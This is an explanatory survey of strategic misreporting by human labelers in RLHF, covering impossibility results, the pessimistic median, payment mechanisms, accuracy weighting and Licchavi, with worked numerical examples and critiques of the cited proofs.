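A labeler judges only the pairs she receives and may never see the answer she wants to defeat, so she has less control than a voter in that respect. But her judgement of one answer also changes the scores of other answers with similar features, because the reward model generalises, and this gives her more control.

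### Overstating an irrelevant feature

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this kind of influence. They describe each output $a$ to a prompt $s$ by a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(s,a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

Each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ pairs. An honest labeler answers according to her true weights $\theta_i$. A strategic labeler answers as if she had different weights, to try to make the final model score as high as possible on her true reward. The developer estimates each labeler's weights separately and looks for the model with the highest average reward across labelers.

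Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about humour. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, while answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. With honest labels, the developer picks X, which is worth 0.5 to each labeler. If the first labeler pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, X appears worth 0 to her, and its total falls from 1 to 0.5, below Y's total of 0.75. The developer then picks Y, which is worth 0.75 to her.

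MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler, but a labeler can still gain by misreporting their preferences. If the second labeler instead gives detail and humour equal weight, X is worth 0.5 to each labeler, while Y is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The developer should pick X, because the worst-off labeler does better under it. But if the first labeler again pretends to dislike humour, they appear to be the worst-off under X, so the developer picks Y.

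One labeler can also do much greater harm. The following numbers fit Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction for eleven labelers:

| | Useful feature | Feature only one labeler wants | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer Y | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Ten labelers each give the useful feature a weight of 0.1, and the eleventh gives the feature she wants a weight of 1. Nobody cares about a third feature, which might be whether the answer uses bullet points. With honest labels, X wins with a total reward of about 1, against 0.01 for Y. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, Y's total reward appears to be 0.99995 and Y beats X. Her reward rises by 0.01, and the other ten labelers lose all of theirs.

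The developer infers the eleventh labeler's weight from her comparisons, since she never states it. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, a consistent labeler looks like one who cares a lot. When nothing else differs, an honest labeler with a weight of 0.1 picks the answer with the useful feature only about 52% of the time. The eleventh labeler picks the answer with bullet points 73% of the time, which makes her preference look ten times as strong.

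The harm depends on that difference in strength. If the other ten also had weights of 1, X would have a total of 10 and one labeler could not overturn it. The proof uses the sum of rewards, although the paper defines welfare as an average. Measured as an average, the loss in this construction shrinks as the number of labelers grows, but the share of welfare lost stays close to 100%.

### How much welfare strategyproofness costs

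Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers. The proof turns an election into a labeling problem by treating each candidate as a possible output, so Gibbard's theorems apply. Collecting more comparisons cannot improve the bound, since it holds even if the developer knows every labeler's reported weights exactly.

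The random dictatorship from the first section shows where the loss comes from. The developer picks one labeler at random and trains the model to give her favourite answer. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. Total welfare is then 1 whichever labeler is picked. The compromise would give a total of 9.9, so the method achieves about a tenth of the best welfare.

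If no utility is negative, random dictatorship also guarantees at least $1/k$ of the best total utility in expectation. It picks each labeler with probability $1/k$, and her favourite answer is worth at least as much to her as the group's best answer. Summing over all labelers gives the guarantee. So, if the bound is right, no strategyproof method has a better worst-case guarantee than random dictatorship.

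The preprint's proof for methods that use chance has a gap, though. It considers only mixtures of dictatorships and choices between two fixed candidates, whereas Gibbard's theorem also permits other rules that depend on one person's ballot. One such rule picks a labeler at random and then chooses between her top two answers by coin toss. It is strategyproof because lying could only put a worse answer into her top two. In the example, it picks the compromise half the time and achieves a welfare of 5.45, more than half of the best possible.

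A different example closes this gap. Suppose each labeler has 99 favourite answers, each worth about 1 to her alone, and ranks the compromise just below them. A strategyproof rule that draws one labeler and treats all answers alike cannot give a lower-ranked answer a better chance than a higher-ranked one, so it picks the compromise at most 1% of the time. Expected welfare falls back to about 1.1.

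Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case, and typical results may be much better. For the five voters in the first section, random dictatorship achieves 3.68 of a possible 4.7, or 78%, although the guarantee is only 20%. However, compromises that nearly everyone likes but nobody ranks first may be common in language, because a model can write an answer that borrows from several others.

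### The pessimistic median

To do better than $1/k$, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the average of the labelers' weights with a median. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights under which a labeler's answers are most probable.) It works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her comparisons.
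2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights she reported.
3. Take the median of the labelers' weights on each feature separately, for every combination of weights in these regions. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and pick the model with the highest score.

The algorithm needs to know which labeler gave which answer, while the standard reward model pools all comparisons.

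It escapes the impossibility by assuming that the average features of the model's outputs can take any combination of values within fixed limits, so the developer can raise or lower one feature without affecting the rest. If the developer knows the labelers' weights exactly, the best model sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum when that median is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote between two options on each feature, so no labeler gains by voting against her own preference, just as nobody gains by misreporting when the outcome is an ordinary median.

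The example with the irrelevant feature violates this assumption, because the developer had to choose between usefulness and bullet points. If a model could provide both, the false claim would do no harm. But many real features conflict. An answer cannot be both very short and very thorough, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request is less helpful to the person asking. Labelers' disagreements are often about such conflicts.

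With a limited number of comparisons, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$'s gain from misreporting is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs she received reveal little about her view of some feature. She cannot change it by lying, because it depends on the pairs and not on her answers. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Some incentive to misreport remains because estimation errors can give a median weight the wrong sign. A labeler with a mild preference may therefore want to answer more consistently than she feels, to make sure the developer reads its direction correctly.

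The other bound concerns welfare. If labelers are honest, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the labelers' pairs cover the best model's behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second is the cost of estimating the weights. Since the second is proportional to $k$, ten times as many labelers would each have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it from growing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for labelers who follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, and extend both results to tasks with several steps.

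The paper concludes that the algorithm approaches the best possible model as labelers and comparisons increase, but this is true only if the labelers' median weight approaches their average. The paper claims to prove this for a broad class of distributions, but the claim fails for skewed ones. In the Pell Grant example, if mentioning the grant is a feature to which 80% of labelers give a weight of −0.1 and 20% a weight of 1, the average weight is 0.12 but the median is −0.1. The algorithm therefore leaves the grant out however many labelers take part, because, like majority voting, it resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel.

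### Charging for influence

If people can pay for their influence, a developer can take strong preferences into account without rewarding exaggeration. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes one language model for several customers with different preferences. The company announces how it will train the model and what each customer will pay. Customers want the model to score well on their own reward and want to pay as little as possible.

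Sun and colleagues show that, without payments, honesty is a strictly dominated strategy under a wide range of training rules, meaning that some false report is better for the customer than the truth whatever the others report. This is worse than ordinary manipulability because a customer can gain from lying without knowing anything about the others.

A standard remedy charges each person for the loss she causes the others. In the earlier example, one labeler wants detail and the other wants humour. If the first labeler reports honestly, the result is answer X, which is also the second labeler's favourite, so the first pays nothing and keeps her 0.5. If she lies and gets answer Y, the second labeler loses 0.5. The first must then pay 0.5 for an answer worth 0.75 to her, which leaves her with 0.25.

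Sun and colleagues tested their payments with the language model Llama-2 7B. In one task, two reward models measured whether an assistant's answers were harmless and whether they were funny. In the other, the reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers distorted the customers' reports by set amounts and calculated the effect on each customer's utility. Customers could gain by misreporting when there were no payments, but the payments made honesty their best option. Sun and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when the reports contain errors.

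The experiments involved no real customers, so they test the incentives but not how people respond to them. The scheme also suits customers better than labelers, because a company normally pays its labelers, and few would accept a fine for having unusual preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues reject payments because they consider them often impractical.

### Giving more weight to accurate labelers

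A developer who works with the same labelers for a long time can reward honest labelers by giving their reports more weight. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) assume that labelers misreport to pull the combined result towards their own preferences. They measure the developer's *regret*, the total extra error compared with relying on the most accurate labeler from the start. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$ if the developer always averages the reports, but only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if the developer adjusts the labelers' weights according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan tested this in simulations.

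Leaving constants aside, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average extra error per round drops from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret is proportional to $T$, that average stays the same no matter how many rounds there are.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the idea to services such as navigation apps. The platform asks workers which of two statements is right, such as "the road is congested" or "the road is clear", and each worker answers with a probability. The platform trains its language model on the weighted average of these reports. It later checks the reports against official data, such as readings from nearly 40,000 traffic sensors in California, and adjusts each worker's weight. Workers want long-term influence or payment, and under this scheme they get the most of it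 by reporting honestly.

As the earlier example of forecasters showed, the platform encourages exaggeration if it penalises workers by the distance between their report and the outcome. Penalising the squared distance removes this incentive, because a worker who believes the probability is 60% then expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she reports 100%.

Hao and Duan prove that a median also has regret proportional to $T$ in this setting, even if every worker is honest. Suppose one worker knows the traffic well and reports probabilities near 0 or 1, while two others always report 50%. The median is always 50%, and the best worker never gets more influence. A method that estimates workers' reliability without checking their reports against the truth has the same problem. The new scheme keeps regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, and a variant does so when only one worker reports in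 each round.

These results depend on having a right answer to check, such as traffic sensor data showing whether a road was congested. No later measurement can show whether a chatbot should have mentioned the Pell Grant. A developer could instead treat agreement with the majority as accuracy, but low-income students would then lose influence for reporting their preferences honestly. Hao and Duan's method can therefore combine people's knowledge, but it doesn't settle conflicts between people who want different things.

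The 2026 experiments with language models trained on real-world data sets showed clear improvements over other schemes. But existing data cannot show how people would have answered under the new weights.

### Limiting each person's pull

*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) presents Licchavi, a system that needs neither payments nor a right answer. It learns a separate model for each user and one shared model. Training penalises each user's model roughly in proportion to its distance from the shared one. A user can therefore pull each parameter of the shared model with at most a fixed force $w$, however extreme her data, and users with little data pull less.

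Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that each user wants the shared model, or some other user's model, to be as close as possible to the one she prefers. They prove that Licchavi is strategyproof if each user provides enough data and her data determine every parameter separately. The problem then splits into one-dimensional problems, and Licchavi behaves like a median in each. The requirement that data determine every parameter separately resembles the assumption behind the pessimistic median, except that the latter concerns what the model can do.

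Without the separation, Licchavi offers no general guarantee. Suppose the shared model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the other users' combined loss is $x^2 + 1.6xy + y^2$. This loss grows slowly when $x$ rises from zero and $y$ falls by the same amount. One more user, who can pull each parameter with a force of at most 1, wants $x=10$ and $y=0$. If she is honest, the shared model settles at (0.5, 0), which is 9.5 from her ideal. If she claims to want (10, −10), it settles at (2.5, −2.5), which is 7.9 from her ideal. She accepts an error in $y$ to get a much larger change in $x$.

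When there are many users, one user can hardly move the shared model, but she may still move it somewhat closer to her ideal by lying. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a limit on her relative gain that depends on how strongly the other users' losses link the parameters. They approximate those losses with a quadratic function and leave the full justification to future work.

They also trained a small language model on tweets from 100 users during the 2016 US presidential election and measured how often the right next word was among its top three predictions. Licchavi improved the shared model about as much as a standard method whose penalty grows with the square of the distance. This suggests that limiting each user's influence need not reduce accuracy, but the users had no reason to lie and did not adapt their tweets to the system.

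### What labelers actually do

The four approaches make different assumptions about labelers, and none has evidence from people who could gain by misleading the system:

| Remedy | What labelers are supposed to want | Evidence besides proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | A final model that suits them | None |
| Payments (Sun and colleagues) | A model that suits them, at a low price | Simulated misreports |
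| Accuracy weights (Hao and Duan) | In 2024, a result close to their own preferences; in 2026, influence or payment | Simulations and existing data |
| Limited pull (Farhadkhani and colleagues) | A shared model, or another user's, close to their own | Accuracy on existing tweets |

The proofs show that labelers with these goals can gain by lying under common training methods, and that each remedy removes or limits the gain if its assumptions hold. Real labelers may not have these goals. Someone hired to compare answers may care mainly about being paid, and may never use the finished model. Her easiest way to earn more may be to work faster or to guess which answers her employer wants her to choose. Either would distort the data without steering the model towards her own preferences.

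Hao and Duan cite two cases of real people misreporting. Weather forecasters tend to exaggerate the chance of rain, which they attribute to a wish for more influence on a platform's combined forecast. Forecasters may have other motives, however, such as avoiding complaints about unexpected rain. In the second case, many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned. This shows that some workers lie about themselves to get better-paid work, but not that they would misreport their preferences to change a model.

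A chatbot's own users have more reason to care about its answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which one she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the quality of such labels, but they worry about carelessness. In their model, a user prefers the first response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer it and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. To estimate $\eta$, they suggest generating the two responses with different language models, one stronger than the other. If people prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time on average, a fully attentive user should pick it in about 70% of her comparisons and a careless one in about 50%. The developer then drops the labels of careless users.

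This filter would miss a strategic user who answers most questions sensibly and lies only about a topic she wants to influence. It could also remove honest people. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, for example, might pick each model half the time and look careless. The developer cannot tell from unusual labels alone whether a person is lying, inattentive or sincerely in the minority.

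The clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation concerns organised campaigns on social media. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite fake reviews, coordinated posts that pose as grassroots opinion, and a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. They warn that the groups behind these campaigns also have a reason to flood the text that language models learn from. Limiting each user's influence gives little protection, because somebody with a thousand accounts can have a thousand times the influence. They therefore argue that developers should train only on data that provably come from known users, though they add that even those users may have reasons to lie.
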